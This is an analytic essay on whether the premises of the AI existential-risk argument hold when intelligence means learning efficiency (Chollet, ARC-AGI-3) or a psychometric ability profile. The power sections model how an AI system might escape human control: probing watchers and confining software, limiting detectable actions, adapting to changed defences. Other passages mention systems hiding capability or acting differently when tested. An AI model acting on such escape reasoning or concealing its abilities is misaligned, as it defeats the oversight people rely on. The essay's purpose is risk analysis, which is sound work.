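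The charge that ARC is too narrow hardly mattered while machines were failing, but it matters a great deal now that the best ones pass. Small networks trained from scratch on grid puzzles support the charge, because they solve a fair share of ARC-AGI-1 and can do nothing else. The success of GPT-6 Astra and later models on both the puzzles and the games of ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against it, because exploring a game with unknown rules is quite different from completing a pattern. But the games also use coloured grids and draw on much the same core knowledge.

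The charge is therefore partly right about the tests. It can be settled using Chollet's standard that benchmark designers should measure how well success on their benchmark predicts success on a range of real-world tasks. For learning efficiency, they would check whether the systems that need the fewest actions in a new game also need the fewest examples to learn, say, an unfamiliar programming language or how to use a new laboratory instrument.

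### From one measure to another

Among people, an inference from skill to learning ability is usually safe, which may be why one word serves for both in ordinary speech. The chess program shows that the inference fails for machines, and the ideal learner shows that the reverse inference, from learning ability to present skill, fails as well. An argument that moves between the two needs a bridge premise, as in this example:

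1. A system learns unfamiliar games from fewer actions than most people need.
2. Systems that learn games efficiently also learn engineering efficiently.
3. The system will get enough information and time to learn engineering.
4. Therefore, it will become a skilled engineer.

The scores on ARC-AGI-3 support only the first step. The second is a claim about transfer, and the small grid-puzzle networks may be counterexamples to it. The third is about opportunity, which an ideal learner may lack. Anyone who infers from a high ability profile that a system learns efficiently has to show that practice and built-in knowledge do not explain the profile. To infer ability at engineering from universal intelligence, one would have to show that engineering resembles the simple environments that get most of the weight in that measure.

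Evidence for such premises must come from machines. Comparing old models with new ones is not enough, because learning efficiency and engineering skill could both rise each year without either contributing to the other.

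## Which premises hold if intelligence is learning efficiency?

Chollet meant his definition to guide research, not to settle an argument about risk, but we can still check which of the five premises hold when "learning efficiency" replaces "intelligence". The 2026 test results give some support to the attainability premise. The growth premise remains open, and the power premise needs another premise linking learning efficiency to power. The orthogonality premise holds, though for a rather weak reason, and the power-seeking premise gets no support.

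### Attainability

Under this definition, the first premise is that AI systems that learn far more efficiently than humans are a realistic prospect. Chollet sees no reason in principle why human efficiency should be an upper limit. If efficiency means using few actions, GPT-6 Astra has already passed the human level on ARC-AGI-3, where it took about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls this a "meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently the model learns.

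*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes another example, SARBLOH, a system that works out how a game behaves and then writes a search program to plan many moves at once. In one run on the 25 public games, it cleared 143 of 183 levels, and its median ratio of actions to the human baseline was 0.77. In a second run, with a briefing and a map, the ratio was 0.68. Both ratios exclude the levels it failed. In the first run, it matched or beat the baseline on 66% of the levels it cleared, about 94 levels, or roughly half of the total.

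Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that Astra's near-perfect score is due to its harness, the software around the model. This hardly affects the premise, which is about AI systems, because a developer can deploy a model together with its harness. But a change of harness can make progress look faster than it was. Constantin notes that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra had used OpenAI's adapter and Sol had used the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

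Pretraining is a more serious problem. Chollet's 2019 paper advises against using this kind of test on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. If pretraining counts as a prior, that advice excludes Astra and every other commercial model.

Suppose the solution to a game is 100 bits long. A person starts with 50 of those bits and receives 80 in play, 30 more than necessary. A model starts with 80 from pretraining and receives 20 in play. If the simplest program that fits the training adds nothing to what each already knows, the difficulty is 0.5 for the person and 0.2 for the model. The person's learning efficiency is then 0.5/1.3, or 0.38, and the model's is 0.2/1.0, or 0.20. The model needed a quarter as much experience as the person but was only about half as efficient. Nobody knows the real figures, so Astra's result is compatible with either ranking.

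The premise also includes the phrase "far more efficiently", but on a fixed task the ratio has a ceiling, because no learner can do better than waste nothing. A perfect learner with the same priors as the person would score 0.5/1.0, or 0.50, which is only 1.3 times the person's score. If the person had needed 950 bits of experience instead of 80, the perfect learner would be ten times as efficient as the person. So machines can be far ahead of people only on tasks that people learn wastefully or can't learn at all. Chollet gives some likely examples: people are good at fitting flat shapes together but much worse in three dimensions and hopeless in four, and they struggle to plan more than a few years ahead.

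ARC Prize reserves the term "artificial general intelligence" for a system that could learn everything people can learn as efficiently as they do. Its games cover a small part of that range. The 2026 results show that machines can learn some unfamiliar tasks from less interaction than people need, which is good evidence for a modest version of the premise. Nobody has yet shown that machines can be far more efficient than people across the whole range, or that they are more efficient at all when pretraining is included.

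### Growth

Under this definition, the second premise is that AI systems that learn efficiently enough can build systems that learn more efficiently, which can build still more efficient ones, and so on. This premise combines the ability to learn with the ability to design, and a system can have one without the other.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a series of systems, each better than the last at intellectual activities, including AI research, so the series is ordered by skill rather than by learning efficiency. Some AI research applies known methods, such as collecting more data or making better use of hardware, and a system that already has those skills needs to learn little. Efficient learning matters more where known methods stop working and experiments are slow. If each experiment takes a month, a researcher who needs five will finish years before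 one who needs fifty.

A series of systems can rise in skill while falling in learning efficiency. Suppose a system reaches a skill of 0.6 at AI research, with priors and experience that add up to 10. Its successor reaches 0.8, but only because it had twice as much training, so its total is 20. If the difficulty is 0.5 for both, the first system scores 0.6 × 0.5/10 = 0.03 and the second scores 0.8 × 0.5/20 = 0.02. By this definition, the successor is less intelligent even though it is better at AI research.

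There is also reason to think efficiency can grow. Chollet suggests that researchers could treat creating an intelligent system as an optimization problem, with a computable approximation of his formula as the target. Machines are often good at optimization once they have a target, so an AI system might do this work too. But it might also find ways to raise the approximate score without any improvement in learning.

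The ceiling limits how far such a series could go on a fixed task. A learner whose priors and experience add up to 8 can double its efficiency three times, which brings the total down to 1, where it has to stop. A chess program that learns from a million games but forgets nearly all of what it learns might start at a total of 10,000, which leaves room for about 13 doublings. Present systems may be far below the ceiling, so growth could still be large before it ended.

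Growth could continue if each system learned a wider range of tasks than the last. Chollet counts a wider scope as higher intelligence, but his formula averages over the scope, so widening it may not raise the score. Suppose a system has a ratio of 0.6 on ten tasks, and its successor has the same ratio on those tasks but can also learn ten more with a ratio of 0.4. If the scope is whatever each system can learn, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If the tester fixes the scope at all twenty tasks and scores each task a system can't learn as zero, the average rises from 0.3 to 0.5. But with a fixed scope, the average stops rising once a system learns every task in it without waste.

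The other possibility is higher skill. Chollet's formula can multiply the ratio by the highest skill a system can reach and by the value of that skill, and neither needs to have a limit. A successor that designs better engines can then score higher without learning more efficiently. But only its skill would have grown, and Chollet's definition was meant to separate skill from intelligence.

### Chollet's essay against an intelligence explosion

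Two years before he published his definition, Chollet argued against the growth premise in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Its critics quote the essay under an earlier title, which had "impossibility" instead of "implausibility". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

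In the essay, Chollet first argues that general intelligence does not exist. He cites the no free lunch theorem and adds that human intelligence is specialized for being human, as an octopus's is for being an octopus. He suggests that a human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to use the eight arms. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it a bad sign that Chollet relied on the theorem, which shows only that no method beats brute-force search on random problems.

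Yudkowsky makes the same objection with an example about predicting a coin. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and poor for most others. Laplace's rule, an old formula for learning from counts, gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the chance is 151/227, or about 67%. Given a few hundred tosses, the rule does nearly as well as the fixed program on the 73% coin, and much better on others. People are more general still, because they can spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which the rule misses. None of these methods would work in a world without patterns, but in our world some methods suit far more problems than others.

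Yudkowsky is right about this, and his point is consistent with Chollet's definition, which requires only that a score refer to some scope, and that scope can be very wide.

Chollet next argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. He writes that children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence. He concludes that improving an AI system's "brain" alone can't make it more intelligent without limit, any more than speeding up the conveyor belt alone can make a factory produce more. Yudkowsky replies that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot of it. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go from scratch and far surpassed human players in three days.

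The 2019 definition fits Yudkowsky's reply better than it fits the essay, because it treats experience as something a better learner needs less of. But AlphaGo Zero is a weak example of learning efficiency, because it played an enormous number of games against itself. Chollet also complained in 2019 that neither AlphaGo nor its successor AlphaZero had found any use outside board games. AlphaGo Zero shows how quickly a machine can gain skill when it can generate its own practice, but not that a machine can learn a lot from little experience.

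Chollet's third argument is that civilization as a whole builds AI, using its books, computers and billions of brains, so a single superhuman AI system couldn't design something greater than itself, just as one person couldn't. Yudkowsky replies that civilization had also built up its knowledge of Go over a long time, and one program overtook it. He adds that the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, so a large group doesn't always think better than one person. These examples are suggestive, but a game requires only thought, while building an AI system also requires chips, electricity and experiments.

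The definition can apply to a group as well as an individual, so it doesn't support either side here. If only a large group can improve AI, thousands of copies of one model might be such a group.

Finally, Chollet argues that self-improvement is already common and doesn't explode. Better robots build better robots, and science produces tools for more science, yet progress is roughly linear because other parts of the system become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks. He adds that some feedback loops, such as the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, are much faster than others. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, they might make progress only 50 times faster because they would still have to wait for experiments. He concedes that recent scientific progress looks roughly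 linear, which he blames on human bureaucracies.

The world economy is a good counterexample to the claim that such processes can't be exponential. But an economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, which is too slow to call an explosion. The real disagreement is about speed, and Chollet's definition doesn't cover how fast one system could improve the next. The definition also can't be used to show whether past progress was linear, because nobody can compute its formula.

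Someone can therefore accept the 2019 definition, measuring intelligence by learning efficiency, without accepting the essay's conclusion, and still expect an intelligence explosion, at least until the systems approach the ceiling. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't establish the growth premise either, and he says he is only judging whether Chollet's arguments are valid. He does warn that something with a limit can still be dangerous, as a supernova is even though it isn't infinitely hot. The same warning applies to the ceiling on learning efficiency.

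### Power

The third premise becomes the claim that AI systems that learn far more efficiently than humans could escape human control and do great harm. One of Yudkowsky's examples counts against it. To show how a large gap in ability can look like magic, he points out that someone from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because it relies on a relation between temperature and pressure that nobody knew then. But people in 2017 had much the same brains as people in 1517 and presumably learned no more efficiently, so their extra power came from five centuries of accumulated knowledge.

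An inefficient learner can still accumulate knowledge if it gets enough data. Suppose a model needs a million examples to learn how to break into computer networks, and a person needs a hundred. If the model gets its million examples, it may become more dangerous than the person. Müller and Cannon, who reject the argument for existential risk, accept that highly capable AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly. Such a system might have very little intelligence by Chollet's definition.

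The models of early 2026 illustrate the gap between skill and learning. ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed at ARC-AGI-3 in three main ways. They identified an action's effect but inferred the wrong general rule, treated a new game as one from their training data, or finished a level without learning how the game worked. The harness explains part of the low scores of that period. The scores also poorly predicted what models could do elsewhere, as GPT-5.6 Sol's work in mathematics showed.

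An efficient learner without experience may be harmless. Chollet writes that a clever person who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", and that exceptional intelligence doesn't by itself bring exceptional power. If it did, he argues, people with very high IQs would already have taken over the world. Aaronson replies by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein.

Yudkowsky replies that people are too alike for the comparison to show much. If a new mental ability required ten genetic components, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. That is too few for evolution to favour the components strongly. Complex abilities therefore tend to be common to the whole species, and even the cleverest people have much the same brain as everyone else. A machine with a different design could differ from us far more than we differ from each other.

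On power, the two disagree less than they seem to. If "intelligence" means learning efficiency, Chollet is right that it confers little power on its own. But Yudkowsky is thinking of a system with access to the internet, which offers far more to learn from than a jungle does. Whether such a system becomes powerful depends on a bridge premise from efficiency to skill and from skill to power, which has four parts:

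1. The system learns skills such as persuasion, engineering and computer security about as efficiently as it learns the tasks in the test.
2. It has enough information about these subjects, and enough time and computing to use it.
3. It becomes more skilled than the people and machines that guard against it.
4. Its skills are enough to overcome any remaining obstacles, such as a lack of money or hardware.

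Researchers could test the first part by comparing how efficiently systems learn games with how efficiently they learn these skills. The second part depends on how people deploy the system, and developers can make it false by restricting what it can see and do. The third part is a comparison, so it is less likely to hold if the guards have equally good AI systems. The fourth part depends as much on the world as on the system.

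Learning efficiency matters most to the bridge premise when information is scarce. Suppose a dangerous skill takes 1,000 bits to learn. One system retains everything it learns but receives only 5 useful bits a day, so it needs 200 days. Another retains only a tenth of what it learns but receives 1,000 useful bits a day, so it needs 10 days. If both received 5 bits a day, the second would need 2,000 days.

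A system trying to escape human control would probably have to work with scarce information. It could learn general facts about computer security from books, but not the habits of the people who watch it or the flaws in the software that confines it. It would have to discover these by trying things, and each attempt might give it away. If every exploratory action carries a 1% risk of detection, a system that needs 500 actions has less than a 1% chance of remaining undetected, compared with 61% for one that needs 50 and 78% for one that needs 25. The ARC Prize Foundation makes the related point that fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards.

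Efficient learning would also help a system cope with changes in the defences against it. People can make stored skills less useful by replacing passwords, rewriting software or moving a system to new surroundings. An efficient learner would soon understand the new arrangement, while a system that knew only the old one would have to start again. This is the best reason to think learning efficiency matters to the power premise, so a system with high scores on ARC-AGI-3 deserves more caution than an equally skilled system without them.

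Even so, ARC-AGI-3 is a poor model of an escape. Nothing in its games moves until the player acts, no one tries to stop the player, and a mistake usually adds only a few actions. During an escape, a human guard may notice a mistake and change the rules. The power premise is therefore weaker if intelligence means learning efficiency than if it means Good's ability to surpass people at all intellectual activities. Efficiency alone gives a machine no power, though it could make a skilled machine much harder to contain.

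### Orthogonality

The fourth premise becomes the claim that more or less any level of learning efficiency can go with more or less any final goal. In Chollet's formalism, the intelligent system (IS) tries to write skill programs that do well on the task, but he writes, "We do not attempt to model why the IS should pursue this goal." The task supplies the scoring rule, and the tester decides how much to value skill at each task. Neither has to match the system's final goal. One system might learn chess for its own sake, and another because a chess prize would pay for more paperclips. If they have the same priors, need the same experience and reach the same skill, they get the same score.

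The definition doesn't constrain a system's goals, so orthogonality holds as a claim about what is logically possible. It doesn't follow that every combination of intelligence and goals is equally likely or easy to build. In practice, test scores depend on goals more than the formula does, because a system whose goals give it no reason to do well, or a reason to seem harmless, may fail to learn tasks it could have learned.

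This is only a partial answer to Müller and Cannon, who ask why a machine that can work out what is relevant to its goal should be unable to question the goal itself. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this problem because nobody tells the player what counts as winning. ARC Prize lists goal-setting among the four abilities the games test. But a player might work out that the goal of a level is to turn every block red, and plan how to do it, without judging whether that goal is worth pursuing.

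Häggström's defence of the risk argument requires a machine that can consider a wider range of means without reconsidering its final goal. The games show that a system can discover and pursue an unstated goal without such reconsideration. But they give the system no reason to question its final goal, so they can't show whether it would do so in other circumstances. Müller and Cannon themselves suggest that there may be a continuum between purely instrumental intelligence and unlimited reflection on goals, and that engineers might find a way to build something in between.

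An efficient learner might learn to make ethical judgments without caring about ethics. The scope of human tasks could include settling disputes fairly, and such a system might soon reach verdicts that most people accept. It could do this by learning to satisfy the scoring rule for fairness, as it learns to satisfy the one for chess. Chollet's formula would not distinguish it from a system that cared about fairness.

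Orthogonality therefore holds under this definition because the definition doesn't measure reflection on goals. The difficulty returns with the power premise if escaping human control requires abilities beyond learning efficiency, including judging which goals matter. The argument would then also need those abilities to be orthogonal to goals, which Müller and Cannon dispute.

### Power-seeking

The last premise becomes the claim that most final goals give an efficient learner reason to gain resources and resist being stopped. Chollet's formalism doesn't support this claim, because the system in it has no stated goal beyond the current task. For simplicity, Chollet also assumes that the system carries nothing over from one task to the next, so it has little use for money or computers that would help later. He notes that the formalism could cover lifelong learning, but this would add memory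 across tasks without giving the system a final goal.

The formula penalizes systems for using more experience but not for using more computing power, so developers who selected systems by it might favour ones that use enormous amounts of computing power. But a system that performs better with more computing power would not necessarily want more of it.

Bostrom's original case for the premise still applies to a system that has a lasting goal and can plan. If that system also learns efficiently, it may find out sooner that more computers would help, or how to prevent people from switching it off. But its reason to get more computers or avoid being switched off comes from its goal and its understanding of what would serve that goal. A high score for learning efficiency doesn't guarantee that a system has either.

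## Which premises hold if intelligence is a measured ability?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about any "level" of intelligence, but *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) objects that nobody has fully characterised these levels. Psychometrics can define a level as a score on one ability or a profile of scores on several. If we replace "intelligence" with these scores, the attainability premise holds for many abilities. The growth premise needs rewording before anyone can test it, and the power premise needs evidence that test scores predict success outside tests. Ability scores have almost no bearing on orthogonality and power-seeking, which concern goals.

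### Attainability

If intelligence is measured by a single score, the first premise becomes the claim that AI systems with far more ability than any human are a realistic prospect. A test can support this claim only if it has items hard enough for such systems. Suppose the 100 hardest items on a test all have a difficulty of 3 in the Rasch model. On average, a system with an ability of 6 gets about 95 of them right, one with an ability of 9 gets 99.8, and one with an ability of 12 gets 99.99. A single mistake in the answer key would hide the difference between the last two.

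Writing harder items doesn't solve the problem by itself. Item response theory estimates an item's difficulty from the results of those who attempt it, so human results can't give a finite estimate for an item that every human fails. Results from machines that sometimes solve the item can, but researchers then have to link the machine scale to the human one. That requires items that people sometimes get right and machines sometimes get wrong, and there will be few of these if machines are far ahead.

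Contests avoid this shortage because the opponents can improve too. Chess players use Elo ratings, which have the same mathematical form as the Rasch model. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 91%. If engine A is 400 points above the best human and engine B is 400 points above A, B should score 99% against the human, even if the two never play. But as Hernández-Orallo notes, such results are relative to the other participants. The 99% prediction also assumes that any system that beats A will do even better against everyone A beats. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite a video game competition that had no such consistent order because different programs did best on different games.

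Calculating difficulty from the task gives "far above human" a clearer meaning. On the scale in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, each extra unit of difficulty doubles the length of the search for a solution. If people can manage tasks up to difficulty 30 and a machine up to 40, the machine's hardest tasks require a search 1,024 times as long as people's hardest tasks. Testers can also place a task on the scale before anyone has attempted it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 mazes and estimated each maze's difficulty from features such as its size. A tester could generate mazes too large for any person to solve and still check a machine's answers by computer.

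Capability, the area under the curve of success against difficulty, does not change when a tester adds tasks that are too hard for the system. Burden and Hernández-Orallo describe a simple learning program with an average score of 0.28 and a capability of 3.32. If the tester kept adding impossible tasks, the average would fall towards zero, but the capability would stay at 3.32.

The difficulty scale doesn't allow a tester to extrapolate. If a machine succeeds at everything up to difficulty 20 and the test stops there, its capability is at least 20, but it might start to fail at 21 or at 200. The tester may also overestimate how hard a task is, because the calculation uses the best solution anyone has found. A machine could find a shortcut showing that a task rated 60 has a difficulty of only 15. And for abilities such as negotiation or vaccine design, nobody knows how to calculate difficulty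 in this way.

Some scales leave no room for "far above". In a toy environment, Burden and Hernández-Orallo define the difficulty of reaching a goal as 1 minus the chance that an agent moving at random will reach it. No task can have a difficulty above 1, so no agent can have a capability above 1. A task that random movement solves once in a thousand attempts has a difficulty of 0.999, and one solved once in a million attempts has a difficulty of 0.999999. These difficulties are almost the same, but on a logarithmic scale they would be about 10 and 20 bits.

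If intelligence is measured as a profile of abilities, the premise could require machines to far exceed humans on some abilities or on all of them. Chess programs have long met the first requirement. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine sets the second, which a machine fails if it is weak in even one ability. The published profiles show such weaknesses, particularly in long-term memory, but the best models of late 2026 may no longer have them.

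### Growth

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is about proportionate increases, but ratios of ability have no meaning on an item response theory (IRT) scale. A "10% increase in ability" is therefore meaningless on that scale, and the thesis is neither true nor false until somebody rewords it.

One way to reword the thesis is in terms of success at harder tasks. Suppose each AI system builds a successor whose odds of solving any given problem in AI design are 1.65 times its own, an increase of 0.5 in ability. If the first system solves a problem 1% of the time, the system ten generations later will solve it 60% of the time. The reworded thesis is that gains like this continue for many generations. It doesn't depend on a choice of scale, and evidence could refute it. For example, it would be false if the increase in ability halved each time, from 0.5 to 0.25 and so on, because no later system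 would solve the problem even 3% of the time.

This version specifies AI design because a gain in general ability might not improve design ability. Chalmers supports his thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design capacity explains why Turing designed a computer and the average human designs nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Chalmers equivocates between intelligence and design capacity, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

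Chalmers could avoid the equivocation by talking about design capacity throughout. But Thorstad replies that the machines Turing designed may have had no design capacity, and that the gap between Turing and an average person may not have been small. Chalmers would need a scale of design capacity to call the gap small. The example also comes from early computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it is poor evidence that growth would continue through many generations.

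Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent quantity and that machines may approach the human level. He mainly doubts that intelligence will grow fast enough for long enough, but he asks for a clearer definition when the claimed growth is enormous. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. He argues that anyone who accepts that figure needs a definition of intelligence that makes it true, and under which such gains also bring either proportionate gains in design ability or immense power. He mentions Chollet's definition as a possible way to quantify intelligence. An IRT score can't meet his demand, because "33 million times more able" has no meaning on its scale.

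Thorstad thinks intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware. He cites a 2022 survey which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. For the games, this contrast depends partly on the rating scale. If we ignore draws, every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a steadily rising rating implies exponentially growing odds. If each 400 points took a hundred times as much computing power, the odds would grow as the square root of computing power, which is slower than the hardware but still exponential over time. But a change of scale can turn any linear growth into exponential growth, so defenders of the growth premise would still have to explain why better odds at chess matter.

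The scale can also affect whether growth is accelerating. Thorstad points out that at 2% a year, exponential growth would take almost 350 years to increase intelligence a thousandfold. On a logarithmic scale, that growth would not be accelerating. Bostrom makes a much stronger claim with his model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. A logarithmic scale doesn't change this, because the logarithm also approaches infinity at 18 months. His claim is therefore meaningful for a measured ability, but it needs far more evidence than steady growth does.

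Some of Thorstad's other objections apply on any scale. One is that good ideas become harder to find. For every billion dollars of research spending, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Another is that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes almost instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. A profile may help locate such bottlenecks. If a tenth of the time spent on AI research depends on an ability that doesn't improve, perhaps the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, gains in other abilities can't speed up the research more than tenfold.

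But diminishing returns don't always slow growth. A commenter on *Summary*, an online summary of Thorstad's paper, points out that the amount of research AI systems can do may grow faster than the difficulty of improving them. Suppose each generation takes 1.5 times as much research as the last but doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do in a year. If the first generation takes a year, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and all the generations are finished within four years unless something else slows progress. If each generation instead takes three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27.

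The same commenter thinks the best arguments for explosive growth don't depend on the word "intelligence". They concern the cost of a year's work by a researcher or an AI system that can do the same job. This avoids the problem with IRT scales because researchers can be counted, and 200 are twice as many as 100. *Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) also replies to critics such as Thorstad and argues that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is nearly as worrying as the strong one but much easier to defend.

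But it isn't clear how many researchers a thousand copies of one AI system are worth. In the online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a critic objected that copies are identical, whereas each human researcher brings new ideas, training and background. One of the paper's authors replied with the example of Ava, a talented engineer. Copies of Ava could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that kept hiring people would have to settle for less talented ones. The critic agreed that a few copies would increase output roughly in proportion, but said that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all of Ava's blind spots, so further copies would add less and less. The two disagree mainly about how soon the returns diminish. Experiments could measure this, but the result would be a fact about research labour. To conclude that AI systems would become "far more intelligent", we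 would also need the premise that more research labour produces systems with much higher abilities.

Growth could also mean greater breadth. *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a project at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), asks whether "breadth growth" could replace the idea of a performance explosion. In a profile, this would mean that each system reaches a given level on more abilities than the last. Such growth supports the growth premise only if the abilities include those needed for AI design, and it ends once a system reaches that level on every ability in the profile.

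### Power

A dangerous system needs abilities that would help it escape human control and do harm. Thorstad observes that without explosive growth, the argument has to rely on more ordinary strengths, such as hacking, social influence and money, rather than the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom attributes to a superintelligence. He thinks nobody has yet shown in enough detail that these ordinary strengths could permanently disempower humanity. A profile at least lets researchers measure some of them separately.

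A system can have a low average score and still have a dangerous ability. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes a system's average performance on a set of problems from its best and worst performance. Suppose there are five ways to get past a guard. System X succeeds 60% of the time with each, while system Y succeeds 98% of the time with one and 5% of the time with the others. X averages 60% and Y about 24%, but Y is more dangerous if each system knows its strengths and can choose its method.

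Greater generality doesn't always mean greater danger. Two agents can both have a capability of 5 if one succeeds at everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond it, and the other succeeds half the time at every difficulty up to 10. If a harmful act has a difficulty of 8, the first agent, which is more general, can't do it, while the second succeeds half the time. Burden and Hernández-Orallo note that, if capability stays the same, a more general system does worse on very difficult tasks, which may be the most dangerous ones. They still expect risk to rise with generality in most cases, because a system that can do many things gives its developers more behaviour to check.

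In practice, high capability often comes without high generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two in 13 analyses of people, animals and machines. It ranged from −0.32 to 0.92, and was close to zero for mazes and some video games. A system's generality is therefore weak evidence of its capability, and anyone arguing that a system is dangerous needs to establish each separately.

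Burden and Hernández-Orallo add a third factor, control, meaning how reliable and deliberate the agent's behaviour is, not how well people control the agent. In their toy environment, an agent tries to reach a goal without falling into a pit, and they argue that more regular movement makes a fall less likely. This result is useful for understanding accidents, but a machine that escaped on purpose might also have a lot of control in this sense. They accept that deliberate behaviour is safer only if the system's goals are safe.

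Much of a system's danger comes from features other than its abilities. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list features such as whether a system runs for long periods without a reset, has a model of itself, can modify its own code, and can be interrupted by an operator. Two copies of one model have the same ability profile. If one answers a single question and then loses its memory, while the other runs for months with access to the internet and its own code, the second has many more opportunities to do harm. A model with very high general ability may therefore pose little danger in a restricted setting.

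*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* doesn't fully cover performance, autonomy and generality. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, bases its proposed risk tiers on autonomy, generality and intelligence, and treats systems that combine all three as the most dangerous. These tiers fit the power premise better than a single score does, because autonomy depends partly on what people allow a system to do.

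The power premise therefore needs a further premise that systems scoring above a certain level on specified abilities would succeed at escaping control and doing harm in open settings, even when people and machines try to stop them. Evidence that scores on some tests predict performance on others gives this only weak support, partly because such predictions for OpenAI's o1 became much less accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks.

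In a contest, difficulty also depends on the opponent. If a system's hacking ability rises by 2 units on an IRT scale and its guards' ability to stop it rises by the same amount, its chance of success stays the same.

Long tasks make small differences in ability matter more. If a plan has 100 steps and a single failure ruins it, a system that completes 95% of steps will carry out the whole plan 0.6% of the time, and one that completes 99% will do so 37% of the time. On a test of separate questions, the same two systems would score only four points apart. We may therefore most need to know a system's ability at the top of the scale, where tests are least precise. The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that the system can't recover from mistakes. An able system might recover from many of its mistakes, but a guard who discovers one could end the attempt. To test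 the bridge premise, researchers would have to measure abilities first and then see how well the measurements predict the results of long, realistic exercises in which skilled defenders respond to the system's actions.

### Orthogonality and power-seeking

A score for mathematics or persuasion measures what a system can do when it tries, not its goals. Even a high score for moral reasoning wouldn't show that the system cares about morality. Like learning efficiency, this definition therefore doesn't limit which goals a system can have at a given level of intelligence.

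If researchers measure dispositions as well as abilities, they can ask how the two are related. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, argues that discussions of AI risk slide between three claims:

- In theory, almost any set of motivations can go with high intelligence.
- There is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly.
- We should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation.

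Bostrom's thesis is a version of the first claim. Only the third claim is about correlation, and the first doesn't imply it. Suppose 99 out of 100 highly able systems were benevolent, but only half of less able systems were. Ability and benevolence would be strongly related, yet the one exception would show that high ability can go with other goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly argues that even a very strong correlation among the motivations of superintelligent systems would be compatible with the possibility claim.

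A correlation would also be hard to interpret. If newer models were both more able and more honest, this might be because companies had improved their training for honesty while making their models larger. A more able model from a company that didn't care about honesty might then be no more honest than a weaker one. A correlation among present models also might not hold for systems far above the human level, just as a success rate on easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones.

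*Orthogonality is expensive* also distinguishes between being able to build an AI system for any goal and being able to build one that can switch goals while it runs. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that instructions could easily change a model's risk aversion and other dispositions, which is some evidence that a system can switch goals while it runs. But a model that takes more risks when instructed to may still have the same final goal, perhaps to follow instructions.

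Dispositions are a poor guide to final goals for other reasons too. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin note that a model may refuse a harmful request and then comply when the wording changes slightly, so one test of its dispositions may not reveal what it will do in other situations. Different goals can also produce the same behaviour. In a maze, one system's goal might be to get out as quickly as possible, and another's might be to avoid stepping on any square twice. If both take the shortest route, a tester who sees only that route can't tell their goals apart.

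Researchers can also study power-seeking as a disposition, by giving a model many different goals, one at a time, and recording how often it tries to acquire resources it doesn't immediately need or to avoid being switched off. If it did so for most of the goals, that would support the premise for systems like it. But the model might behave differently if it recognised the test, and the goals tested might not resemble those future systems will have. Power-seeking also depends on the form of the goal. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* suggests giving systems goals with a maximum, beyond which further effort is futile. A system whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips has less reason to acquire a second factory than one whose goal is to have as many as possible, although it may still try to protect the 100 it has.

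### Equivocation between abilities

Profiles make the argument more precise, but they can also reintroduce the original equivocation. The attainability premise might be true of mathematics, the growth premise of AI design, and the power premise of hacking and persuasion. If "ability" covers all of these, each premise can be true without the conclusion following. A system that far surpasses people at mathematics may be unable to design its successor, and one that is good at designing AI systems may be poor at hacking.

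The meaning of "intelligence" can also shift between competence and the capacity to learn. In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler observes that the word is used for both and holds that the two are separable in practice. A profile without tests of learning measures only competence, so a high score on it can't support a premise about what a system will soon learn to do.

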